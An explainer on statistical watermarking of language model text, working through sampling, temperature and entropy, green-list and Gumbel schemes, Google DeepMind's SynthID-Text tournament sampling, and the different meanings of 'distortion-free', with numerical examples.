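# Statistical watermarks in language model text: how they are made, detected and argued over

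## How a language model picks its words, and where a watermark fits in

A statistical watermark is a pattern in a language model's word choices. Readers cannot see the pattern, but someone who holds a secret number, called the key, can test for it. Google DeepMind has marked text from its Gemini models this way since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, an explainer from August 2026. That same month, the AI company Anthropic announced a watermark for its Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) attributes the decision to the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content.

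In autumn 2022 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working with OpenAI, devised what he believes was the first statistical watermark for language model text. He described it that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, but never wrote it up as a paper. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype. Aaronson recalls in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (2026) that OpenAI's leadership decided against using it, mostly for fear that customers would dislike the idea and switch to a competitor that didn't watermark its text. In January 2023 Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a different scheme, with a statistical test and experiments, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's, which builds on Aaronson's.

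All of these schemes act at the same moment, when the software picks the next word.

### Tokens, probabilities and the draw

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 or more of them. To continue a text, the software feeds the model everything so far, including the user's prompt. The model returns a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. If token *k* has the score *l*ₖ, its probability is exp(*l*ₖ) divided by the sum of exp(*l*) over all tokens. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

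Anthropic's announcement uses a sentence about the weather, which will do here with some round numbers added. Suppose that after "The weather today was cold and" the model gives these probabilities:

- grey: 0.5
- overcast: 0.3
- cloudy: 0.2

A real distribution also has a long tail of thousands of unlikely tokens, "sugary" among them, which the example leaves out.

The usual method is sampling, which means drawing a word at random according to the probabilities. One way to do this is to generate a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.5, the next word is "grey"; from 0.5 to 0.8 it is "overcast", and above 0.8 it is "cloudy". Over a thousand runs, "grey" would come up about 500 times. The neural network computes the probabilities before the draw, so a provider can change how the draw works without retraining the network. This is why Aaronson called his watermark a wrapper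 over the neural net.

Temperature is a setting that reshapes the distribution before the software draws a token. The software divides every logit by the temperature and then applies softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more even. Dividing by zero is impossible, so "temperature zero" by convention means always taking the most likely token, which is also called greedy decoding.

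| Temperature | grey | overcast | cloudy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 1.23 bits |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 bits |
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% | 1.56 bits |

The last column gives the entropy, which measures how open the choice is. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the tokens, where *p* is a token's probability. It is zero when only one token is possible, and its maximum for three tokens is about 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely.

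Entropy matters more to watermarking than any other quantity, because a watermark can only be placed where the model has more than one plausible next token. After "Barack" the next token is nearly always "Obama", and after "2 + 2 =" it should be "4". No scheme can put a signal there without making the text wrong. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues point out in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) that if a model's output is fully deterministic, a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities intact can't be detected. They also found that a model tuned to follow instructions tended to leave less room for a watermark than models for open-ended text.

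Views differ on how much room computer code leaves for a watermark. Anthropic expects code to carry less of the mark than most prose does, and gives comments as an example of where the mark can go. Aaronson thinks most code has plenty of entropy, because a programmer can freely choose variable names, spacing and whether to write c=a+b or c=b+a. Both views could be right for different kinds of code.

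### What goes wrong with the likeliest word

If the model rates "grey" highest, it may seem odd to ever print anything else. Researchers tried the alternative, and the results were bad.

The classic study is *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which had GPT-2 Large, a strong model at the time, continue 5,000 passages from the web for up to 200 tokens each. When the software always chose the most likely token, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a loop, which the study defined as a phrase repeating at least three times at the end, compared with 0.28% of human text. Each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next one. Beam search, which searches several tokens ahead for the most probable sequence, still produced loops in 28.94% of cases.

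Plain sampling from the full distribution rarely looped (0.22%), but the text drifted into nonsense, because thousands of unlikely tokens add up to a fair chance of picking a bad one. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold and samples from those. With a threshold of 0.8, the weather example would lose "cloudy", and "grey" and "overcast" would rise to 0.625 and 0.375. Developers call this threshold top_p. A related setting, top_k, keeps a fixed number of tokens instead.

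Researchers disagreed for some years about why the loops arise. In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Li, Lan and colleagues traced them largely to the training data. Loops correlated strongly with repetition in that data, and weakening the model's attention to repeated words during training greatly reduced the looping.

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so its 73.66% figure should not be applied to a 2026 model, but the problem persists. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. This is a vendor's advice and not a published experiment, but Google's later changes are consistent with it. From Gemini 3.6 Flash onward, Google ignores any temperature, top_p or top_k that a developer sends. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release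 notes* for October 2026 warn that setting any of these parameters can produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* cautions that text from six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer has changed the temperature, top_p or top_k. One likely reason is that a low temperature reduces entropy, as the table above shows, and so leaves less randomness for the watermark to use.

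Even when the text doesn't loop, the most likely token is not necessarily the best word. A token's probability reflects what tends to come next, given the model's training, and good writing often departs from that. Holtzman and colleagues found that human text was, word for word, much less probable under the model than text from beam search, and they conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious. Synonyms also affect which token ranks first. In the weather example, "overcast" and "cloudy" mean almost the same thing and together have a probability of 0.5, as much as "grey". "Grey" ranks first only because the probability of cloud cover is split between two words.

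Little of this is disputed. John Gruber, a technology blogger who objects to Claude's watermark, accepts in *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026) that temperature zero gives worse prose, and compares using it to smoothing all the noise out of a photograph.

### Why there is no original text to alter

Because the software samples, the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. Suppose twenty tokens in an answer each have three options, as in the weather example, the other tokens are fixed, and no choice affects later ones. Then there are 3²⁰ possible answers, or about 3.5 billion. If the most likely option has a probability of 0.5 each time, the answer that uses it all twenty times has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

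A language model's text comes into existence only as its words are drawn, so there is no finished original in which a second program swaps some of the words for worse ones. Aaronson says the supposed original document "was only ever a cloud of probabilities". Marked and unmarked answers are both possible texts drawn from those probabilities.

A badly designed watermark could still make poor answers more common, and users would be right to object. The sensible comparison is between the distribution of answers a model gives with the watermark and the distribution it gives without it. Some schemes shift the probabilities on purpose, while others preserve them on average over keys.

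### Random numbers that someone can recompute

Most software gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the seed and computes a long series that only looks random. The same seed always gives the same series. Sebastian Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* illustrates this with the weather sentence, where the program always picks "overcast" with seed 42 and "grey" with seed 99. A commenter on Aaronson's 2026 post pointed out that large AI services almost certainly sample this way already, because pseudorandom generators are faster and easier to run at scale than hardware that measures physical noise. If so, a watermark that only changes the source of the draw replaces one pseudorandom source with another.

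A watermarking program uses a key and the last few tokens of the text to calculate the numbers used to pick the next token, so someone with the key can recompute them later. Without the key, nobody can in practice distinguish these numbers from random ones. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves off the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game plays the same, but an observer who knows pi can check the moves afterwards. The comparison holds, except that anybody can look up pi, while the provider keeps the key secret.

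Another of Aaronson's readers raised a complication. Suppose the key and the words "cold and" yield the number 0.63, and the program prints "overcast". Someone checking the text later can recompute 0.63, but to know that 0.63 led to "overcast", they would need the model's probabilities at that point, which depended on a prompt they have never seen.

Aaronson regards this as the main technical problem his scheme solved. The solution is to give each candidate word its own number. Say the key and the words "cold and" yield 0.31 for "grey", 0.92 for "overcast" and 0.47 for "cloudy" (the figures are invented). The program combines these numbers with the model's probabilities so that a high number makes a word more likely to be chosen, which here favours "overcast". The checker needs only the text and the key, not the prompt or the model. They read "cold and overcast", recompute 0.92, and move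 on to the next word.

A single high number doesn't show that a text is watermarked, since any writer might have put "overcast" there. But over a long text, the average is higher for watermarked text than for unmarked text, where high and low numbers balance out. Aaronson reported that OpenAI's prototype got a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens.

The calculation includes the preceding tokens so that the preferences keep changing. If the key alone set the numbers, "overcast" would have an advantage everywhere, and readers might notice the model overusing it. Including the preceding tokens gives "overcast" an advantage after "cold and" but perhaps not after "damp and". Because the calculation uses only the last few tokens, a checker can test an excerpt without the rest of the document.

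In nearly all schemes, the key and the preceding tokens influence each choice, and a test detects the accumulated effect. The schemes differ in how they influence the choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues raise the probabilities of a secret part of the vocabulary, while Aaronson's scheme uses the key to make the random draw itself. Kuditipudi and colleagues take their random numbers from a long secret sequence instead of computing them from the preceding tokens, and their detector searches for the stretch of the sequence that best fits the text.

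### Other ways to trace machine-written text

People use the word "watermark" for several other things, and each of them fails in a different way.

A program could mark an answer by scattering hidden characters through it as a code, using characters that take up no space on the screen. Anyone who knows about them can remove them with a search-and-replace, and retyping the text removes them too. Claude's watermark is a pattern in the visible words and adds no characters, so it survives copying and pasting.

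Signed metadata is a label attached to a file. The common standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Both camera makers and AI companies use it. When Claude produces an image in a supported format, Anthropic attaches a cryptographically signed note recording that Claude made or processed the file. Any C2PA-aware tool can read the note without a secret key. Because the note is stored alongside the content rather than in it, taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format can remove it.

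A provider could also keep a copy of everything its model writes and look up suspect texts. Aaronson considered this in 2022 and thought it might be necessary in high-stakes cases involving law enforcement. His main worry was privacy, because the results could reveal how other people had been using the model. A match can also fail to show that a text came from the model, because a list of the first hundred prime numbers, for example, will be in the database even if a person typed out the copy being checked.

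Style detectors such as Pangram work without the provider's cooperation, by looking for habits that models have picked up. Anthropic says that AI models in general favour the "this isn't X, it's Y" construction and overuse "quietly". An account of Pangram, quoted by a reader under Aaronson's 2026 post, attributes these habits to the later stages of training, which give a model strong preferences. According to that account, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were the hardest to detect because they only imitated the range of human writing. A style detector can therefore flag text from many companies' models, but it may also flag a person who writes like one of them. A watermark test looks for one key, so Anthropic's test can detect Claude's text but not Gemini's.

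## Marking text by favouring a secret list of words

At each step, the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, makes every green token more likely, and then samples as usual. A checker with the key can later recompute the lists and count the green tokens, which are more common in marked text than would be expected by chance. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a built-in version that developers running open models with the library can switch on with a few lines of code.

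### One step, with numbers

After the model has returned its logits, the program does four things:

1. It hashes the last few tokens together with the key. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random, and the same input always gives the same number.
2. It seeds a pseudorandom generator with that number and uses it to split the vocabulary. A fixed share of the tokens, written γ (gamma), becomes the green list, and the rest become the red list.
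3. It adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
4. It applies softmax to the new logits and samples a token.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's weight in the softmax formula by *e*^δ, which is about 7.39 when δ is 2. Let *G* be the combined probability of all the green tokens before the bonus. A token that had probability *p* now has:

- *p* × *e*^δ / (*G* × *e*^δ + 1 − *G*) if it is green
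- *p* / (*G* × *e*^δ + 1 − *G*) if it is red

In the weather example, "grey" had a probability of 0.5, "overcast" 0.3 and "cloudy" 0.2. Suppose the hash of "cold and" makes "overcast" green and the other two red. With δ at 2, "overcast" rises to 0.76, "grey" falls to 0.17 and "cloudy" to 0.07. "Grey" is still two and a half times as likely as "cloudy", because the bonus does not change the relative odds of two tokens of the same colour.

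The original implementation makes each green list by shuffling the whole vocabulary and taking the first part, so every list has the same size. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) replaces the shuffle with a separate pseudorandom coin flip for each token. For a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and γ of 0.5, the green list then averages 75,968 tokens with a standard deviation of about 195, so the variation in size hardly matters for detection.

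### The list changes at every step

The split depends on the preceding tokens, so each token is green in about a fraction γ of contexts. A model with this watermark therefore doesn't favour any fixed list of words.

However, under a given key, the same context always gives the same green list. If the program hashes only the previous token, the same list applies after every "the". The watermark therefore favours certain pairs of words, though not any word in general. Hashing two or more tokens ties the preferences to longer phrases, which recur less often. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 possible one-token contexts and 2.5 billion two-token contexts.

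### Why the model sometimes loses its preferred word

A watermark is distortion-free if each token's probability, averaged over all possible keys, equals the probability the model gave it. The green-list scheme is not distortion-free.

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, exactly one of them is green, and δ is 2. If the likelier token is green, its probability rises to 0.9 × 7.39 / (0.9 × 7.39 + 0.1), or about 0.985. If the other token is green, the likelier token's probability falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 7.39), or about 0.549. Over many keys the two cases come up equally often, so the likelier token's probability averages about 0.77 instead of 0.9. The average drops because a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1 but can fall by much more.

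That average leaves out the steps where both tokens have the same colour, when the bonus cancels and the likelier token's probability stays at 0.9. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a particular one of two tokens is green and the other is red, which is close to γ(1 − γ) in a large vocabulary. With γ at 0.5 that chance is about a quarter, and since either token can be the green one, the colours differ about half the time. Over all four colourings, the likelier token's probability averages about 0.83, so the model would pick its second choice about 17% of the time instead of 10%.

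The complaint that a watermark sometimes stops a model from using its preferred word is correct for green-list schemes, and specialists don't dispute it. Goldwasser's teaching notes, *Watermarking Large Language Models*, put green lists under "biased watermarks", and *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival scheme, also classes them as not distortion-free.

The figures above don't apply to Claude, because Anthropic adapted its watermark from SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that has no green list. Some of the public argument over Claude's watermark began with a wrong guess that it used one. UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof*, an August 2026 article, described a green list as the likely mechanism but clearly labelled this as speculation. A commenter under Aaronson's 2026 post suggested that Gruber's objections came largely from an explainer that demonstrated a green-list scheme, and added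 that the objections would be partly justified if Claude used one.

### How entropy limits the harm

The size of the distortion depends on how evenly probability is spread across the possible tokens. The table repeats the two-token calculation for other starting probabilities, again with one green token and δ = 2.

| Likelier token before | If it is green | If it is red | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
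| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.945 | 0.240 | 0.593 |
| 0.9 | 0.985 | 0.549 | 0.767 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.931 | 0.965 |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.993 | 0.996 |

When the model is nearly certain of the next token, the bonus is too small to change the outcome. It still writes "Obama" after "Barack" and "4" after "2 + 2 =", even when those tokens are on the red list. When the options are equally likely, the key has a large effect on each choice, but the probabilities averaged over keys don't change, and a reader loses nothing if the model rated the words equally good. The damage is greatest between these extremes. With two tokens, it peaks when the likelier one starts at a probability of about 0.85, which drops to about 0.71 on average. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found the same pattern for the scheme in general, with tokens of moderate entropy affected most and tokens of very high or very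 low entropy barely affected.

There is also a limit to how much the bonus can promote an odd word. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2024) proved in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* that, for a given green list, the probability of any token or group of tokens changes by at most a factor of *e*^δ. With δ at 2, the probability of a word like "sugary" could rise from one in a million to at most about seven in a million. The increase matters more for unlikely tokens taken together, because a combined probability of 1% could in the worst case rise to nearly 7%.

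Later variants try to avoid the middle cases, where the bonus does harm. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes one that adds no bonus where entropy is below a threshold. Another adds none where the green tokens' combined probability is too low, for example 0.15 or less. In the 0.9/0.1 example, the second rule would leave the likelier token at 0.9 when only the other token is green, but would still raise it when it is green itself. Its average probability over the possible green lists would therefore be above 0.9, so this variant isn't distortion-free either. *TextSeal* explains a related method that is distortion-free, which shuffles the vocabulary using a key and applies a bias that cancels out over all the shuffles.

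### Choosing the size of the bonus

Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a "hard" version, in which the program never prints a red token. It is very easy to detect. With half the vocabulary red at each step, someone who doesn't know the lists has one chance in 65,536 of avoiding red for 16 tokens in a row. But "Obama" would be red after "Barack" under half of all keys, and the model would then have to write something else. They offered the hard version as a proof of concept and recommended the "soft" version with the bonus δ, which approaches the hard version as δ grows without limit.

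The next table shows the benefits and drawbacks of a larger δ. The middle columns again follow a token that starts at 0.9, with exactly one of two tokens green. The last column comes from an experiment in which Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, write about 500 marked texts of 200 tokens for each setting, with half the vocabulary green. They set the detector so that, in theory, it would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

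| δ | Likelier token if red | Average | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.864 | 76.7% |
| 2 | 0.549 | 0.767 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 0.057 | 0.528 | 99.6% |

Raising the bonus from 1 to 2 greatly improves detection. Raising it from 2 to 5 adds only about one percentage point and nearly turns the scheme into the hard version. In the guide to their code, Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest values between 0.5 and 2 for normal use, with 2 as the default. They say models tuned to follow instructions may need more, because these models are often overconfident, so a small bonus changes few of their choices. This is an awkward trade-off for chatbot providers, because the models with the least room for a mark need the largest bonus.

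Most of the misses were due to low entropy. In the same experiment with δ at 2, the detector caught every text in the top three quarters by entropy. It typically failed on passages where the model recited a news story from its training data almost word for word, or filled in a rigid template of dates and times. A soft green list does little harm to such text, but the watermark it leaves is weak.

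### Choosing the share of green tokens

A smaller green list makes each green token stronger evidence, because fewer would appear by chance. When the model's probabilities are spread over many tokens, the green ones start with a combined probability of about γ. A δ of 2 then raises the green share from 50% to 88% if γ is 0.5, and from 25% to 71% if γ is 0.25. With the smaller list, green tokens make up less of the text but exceed chance by a larger factor.

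In practice, the share of the vocabulary that is green matters little. At a δ of 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 99.4% of texts with a quarter of the vocabulary green and 98.4% with half. At a δ of 1, they detected 72.9% with a quarter and 76.7% with half. In a later guide, they recommend a share of 0.25 but call the effect minor. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which adapts the idea to models that don't write strictly from left to right, tested shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and found no significant change in the trade-off between detectability and quality.

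### Choosing how many earlier tokens to hash

Raising this setting, written *h*, makes the lists harder to discover but the watermark less resistant to editing. With *h* at 1, an outsider can collect a lot of marked text and see which tokens follow a common word such as "the" less often than expected. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls for a more secure rule where the provider wants to keep the scheme secret. Someone who can query the detector could also work out the lists by trial. For a vocabulary of 50,000, mapping all of them would take about 2.5 billion tokens of queries with *h* at 1, and about 125 trillion with *h* at 2.

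A second drawback of a very short context is that the same combinations of context and token recur. A well-designed detector counts each combination only once, and *AutoMark* (2026) notes that this leaves less evidence when *h* is 0 or 1.

A long context makes the mark fragile. If each list depends on the previous five tokens, changing one token in the finished text scrambles the next five lists. With half the vocabulary green, this can make up to 2.5 more tokens red on average. For this simple form of hashing, Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested basing each list on the previous two or three tokens (*h* = 2 or 3).

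They also devised a way to use a longer context while limiting the damage from edits. Before choosing a token, the program hashes each candidate with each of the previous *h* tokens separately, and the smallest resulting number decides the candidate's colour. Each choice therefore depends on only one earlier token, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Changing one earlier token disturbs a given position with a probability of only 1/*h*. The method takes more computing time because the program has to hash every candidate. The released code is slow, but they expect the extra time to be negligible in a well-engineered system. They recommend a version of this rule called SelfHash, with *h* set to 4, as the default.

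### A list that never changes

Zhao and colleagues instead set *h* to zero to make the mark harder to edit out. Their Unigram scheme uses the key once to split the vocabulary and adds δ to the same green tokens at every step. When each list depends on the previous token, replacing a word can change both its own colour and the next word's. Under Unigram it can change only its own, and Zhao and colleagues proved that their scheme withstands twice as many edits.

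A critic can fairly say that this scheme favours a list of words, because the list stays the same until the provider changes the key. In the weather example, if "overcast" is green and "grey" and "cloudy" are red, a δ of 2 raises the probability of "overcast" from 0.3 to 0.76 every time. An outsider who counts words in enough marked text may be able to work out the list. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a useful attack is surprisingly hard without access to the original model, and that a provider could replace the list from time to time.

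A fixed list also makes it harder to guarantee that human writing won't be flagged by mistake. If "overcast" is green, a person who writes a long article about overcast skies adds a green token with each use. The guarantee that Zhao and colleagues give against false positives therefore depends on how often a text repeats its most common token. In ordinary language that count typically grows in proportion to the length of the text, as *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) observes, so a longer text doesn't reduce the problem.

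*OpenStamp* (2026) is a compromise designed for open-source models. It uses a limited number of green lists, prepared in advance, and the context determines how strongly each one applies. The favoured words still vary, so the lists are harder to work out, but several lists can be partly active at once, which weakens the signal from each.

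## Marking text by replacing the random draw

Aaronson's scheme computes the random draw from the key and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. SynthID-Text, the basis of Claude's watermark, spreads the key's influence over many small steps. The main side effect of a fixed key is that it makes a model's answers less varied. Two later designs, Meta's TextSeal and OpenAI's textGrain, try to limit this.

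### The Gumbel scheme

Specialists call Aaronson's rule the Gumbel scheme, after a probability distribution that appears in one way of writing it. At each step the program does three things:

1. It computes a number *r* between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, using the key, the last few tokens of the text and the candidate token itself.
2. It raises each token's *r* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token.
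3. It prints the token with the largest result.

Here is the weather example with two different sets of keyed numbers.

| | grey | overcast | cloudy | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability *p* | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Power 1/*p* | 2 | 3.33 | 5 | |
| First set of *r* | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | |
| Result | 0.36 | 0.475 | 0.002 | overcast |
| Second set of *r* | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | |
| Result | 0.81 | 0.475 | 0.002 | grey |

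An unlikely token's *r* is raised to a high power, which shrinks any number between 0 and 1. With the first set, "cloudy" would have needed an *r* above 0.86 to be chosen over "overcast". "Sugary", with a probability of one in a million, would have needed an *r* above 0.999999.

If the *r* values are random, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigned it. Token *i*'s result, *r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ), is below a given level *x* whenever *r*ᵢ is below *x*^*p*ᵢ, which happens with probability *x*^*p*ᵢ. The probability density at *x* is therefore *p*ᵢ*x*^(*p*ᵢ − 1). For token *i* to be chosen with the result *x*, all the other results must be below *x*. Their probabilities multiply, and since the other tokens' *p* values add up to 1 − *p*ᵢ, the product is *x*^(1 − *p*ᵢ). Multiplying this by the density cancels every *x* and leaves *p*ᵢ. Adding up over all values of *x* from 0 to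 1 gives *p*ᵢ, the model's probability for token *i*.

*TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), describes the same rule as a race. Each token runs a lane of length −ln *r* at speed *p*, and the first to finish is printed. With the first set of numbers, "grey" takes 0.51/0.5 = 1.02 units of time, "overcast" 0.22/0.3 = 0.74 and "cloudy" 1.20/0.2 = 6.02, so "overcast" wins, as it does in the table. Describing the rule this way makes some of the later improvements easier to follow.

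Some software already draws tokens this way without a watermark. Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz (2026) explain in *Watermarking in vLLM* that the standard sampler in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, adds random "Gumbel noise" to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum, which is the same rule in another form. To add the watermark, they replaced the random numbers with numbers computed from a key and, by default, the last four tokens.

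The mark is in the *r* values of the printed tokens, which tend to be high. A result in *TextSeal* implies that a printed token with probability *p* has an average *r* of 1/(1 + *p*). That is 0.77 for "overcast". For a token with probability 1, it is 0.5, the same as in unmarked text, so forced words carry no signal.

The proof assumes truly random numbers, but a watermark's numbers only look random, and the program computes them from the text it has just written. Lattimore (2026) points out in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* that the usual assumptions are therefore "not strictly-speaking correct". Cryptographic arguments can justify treating the numbers as random. Their dependence on the preceding text matters when the same few tokens occur twice, because the program then computes the same numbers again.

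### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in *Nature* in 2024 by Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes SynthID-Text, which chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The program draws several candidates from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. The key, the recent tokens and the candidate determine the candidate's mark *g*, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the marks in a pair differ, the candidate marked 1 advances. If they are the same, the program picks one of the two at random. Three layers reduce eight candidates to four, then two, then one, and each layer has its own set of marks.

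The effect of one layer has a simple formula. Let *G* be the total probability of all tokens marked 1. A token marked 0 can only get through against another 0, and then half the time. It can be either member of the pair, so its new probability is 2 × *p* × (1 − *G*) × ½, or *p*(1 − *G*). A token marked 1 always beats a 0 and beats another 1 half the time, which gives 2 × *p* × (1 − *G* + *G*/2), or *p*(2 − *G*). Both cases fit one expression:

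new probability = *p*(1 + *g* − *G*)

Suppose "grey" and "cloudy" have the mark 1 and "overcast" has the mark 0. Then *G* is 0.7, so the probabilities of "grey" and "cloudy" each rise by 30% and the probability of "overcast" falls by 70%. The next table also shows the opposite marks, for which *G* is 0.3.

| | grey | overcast | cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Marks 1, 0, 1 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
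| Marks 0, 1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Averaged over all patterns of marks, the token keeps its probability *p*. Each pattern is as likely as its opposite, and the opposite pattern changes the factor 1 + *g* − *G* to 1 − *g* + *G*. The two factors add up to 2, so their average is 1.

The next layer applies the same formula to the new probabilities. If the first layer produced 0.65, 0.09 and 0.26, and the second layer's marks are 0, 1 and 1, then *G* is 0.35 and the probabilities become 0.42, 0.15 and 0.43. Averaging over the second layer's marks gives the first layer's output, and averaging that over the first layer's marks gives the model's probabilities, so any number of layers preserves them on average. Dathathri and colleagues used 30 layers in their experiments. A literal tournament would need 2³⁰ candidates, over a billion, for every token,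 so the software applies the formula 30 times.

The multiple rounds of tournament sampling still take some computation. Rialland and colleagues cite them as a drawback, and *TextSeal* reports that its Gumbel-based sampler ran three times as fast as SynthID-Text.

Each match must have exactly two candidates to preserve the model's probabilities on average. The example that showed the green list's distortion had two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the likelier token has the mark 1 and the other has 0, the other wins only when the program draws it twice, so the likelier token's probability is 1 − 0.1², or 0.99. If the marks are reversed, the likelier token wins only when the program draws it twice, which has a probability of 0.9², or 0.81. These average 0.9, the model's original probability. With three candidates, the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.729, which average 0.864. Dathathri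 and colleagues also describe these larger matches, which strengthen the mark but change the model's probabilities.

| Scheme | Likelier token's probability, depending on the key | Average over keys |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 2 | 0.549, 0.9 or 0.985 | 0.83 |
| One tournament layer | 0.81, 0.9 or 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Gumbel | 0 or 1 | 0.9 |

The Gumbel scheme has the most extreme effect under any one key, because the key determines which token is chosen. If one token has a 90% probability and another has 10%, the scheme picks the likelier token under nine keys in ten and the other under the rest.

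### What "distortion-free" can mean

The average over keys is the right measure for a single choice. The provider picked its key at random, without knowing anyone's prompt, so one choice made with it is as fair as one made with dice. But the provider then uses the same key for the rest of the answer and for millions of other answers. Whether those choices also look like independent draws is a further question, and Dathathri and colleagues separate the possible guarantees by how much text they cover:

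- One token: averaged over keys, each next token has the probability the model gave it, given the text so far.
- One text: averaged over keys, each complete answer has the probability the unmarked model would give it.
- Many texts: a whole collection of answers written with the same key has the same joint probabilities as a collection of unmarked answers.

Kuditipudi and colleagues state that Aaronson's Gumbel watermark is not distortion-free, while *TextSeal* and Sander and colleagues call it distortion-free. Both claims are correct because they use different definitions. The basic scheme meets the one-token definition, but it does not give the guarantee for a whole text that Kuditipudi and colleagues require.

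### When the same context comes up twice

If the same four tokens occur twice in an answer, the program computes the same numbers for choosing the next token both times. Suppose the model is split evenly between the same two words at both places. Without a watermark, the two choices would agree half the time. Under the Gumbel scheme they always agree, even though each word is still chosen half the time when averaged over keys.

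Tournament sampling weakens this effect without removing it. With one layer, the two choices agree about 56% of the time. The formula above implies that with 30 layers they agree at least 89% of the time.

Kuditipudi and colleagues found that schemes of this type repeated certain tokens too often, and that the bias was clearly noticeable for prompts such as "Give me a list of 20 movies." Lists are prone to this because their numbering and line breaks keep bringing back the same short contexts. Repetition can also lead to more repetition, because once a context recurs and the program picks the same token again, the next context is a repeat too. *TextSeal* warns that plain Gumbel sampling can get stuck in a loop this way, much like the loops that come from always choosing the most likely word.

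The standard remedy is repeated context masking, which Dathathri and colleagues use in SynthID-Text. The program keeps a list of the contexts it has used in the current answer. When one comes up again, it draws the next token with ordinary random numbers. This restores the guarantee for a whole text, but tokens drawn this way carry no watermark.

How much of the watermark signal masking removes depends on the text. Meta's researchers left masking out of most of their experiments with the first TextSeal, because repeats are rare when the context is at least three tokens long. Five months later, Sander and colleagues wrote that contexts repeat often in code and in long reasoning traces. A provider whose model mostly writes code therefore has more reason to use masking, but will also lose more of the signal by using it.

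*AutoMark* has a way to keep the mark at repeated contexts, which is easiest to understand as a race between tokens. When the first token finishes, the distances the others have left to run are as random as the original lane lengths. This is because the lengths are exponential random numbers, so the distance a token has covered doesn't help predict how much is left. The program can therefore use the remaining distances for the second draw, once it has given the winner a new number. The second choice is then independent of the first, and someone with the key can still recompute it.

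### Two schemes with stronger guarantees

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem by taking their random numbers from a long secret list instead of the context. For each answer, the program starts at a random place in the list and uses one entry per token. If the list is longer than the answer, no entry is used twice in that answer, so the guarantee holds for the whole text, even if it is repetitive. The random starting point also lets the same prompt produce different answers.

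This makes checking harder, because the checker has to search the list for the starting place. A longer list makes two answers less likely to share the same numbers, but it also slows the search and makes chance matches more likely. The guarantee is only approximate across many answers, and each check must take longer the more answers the provider wants to cover.

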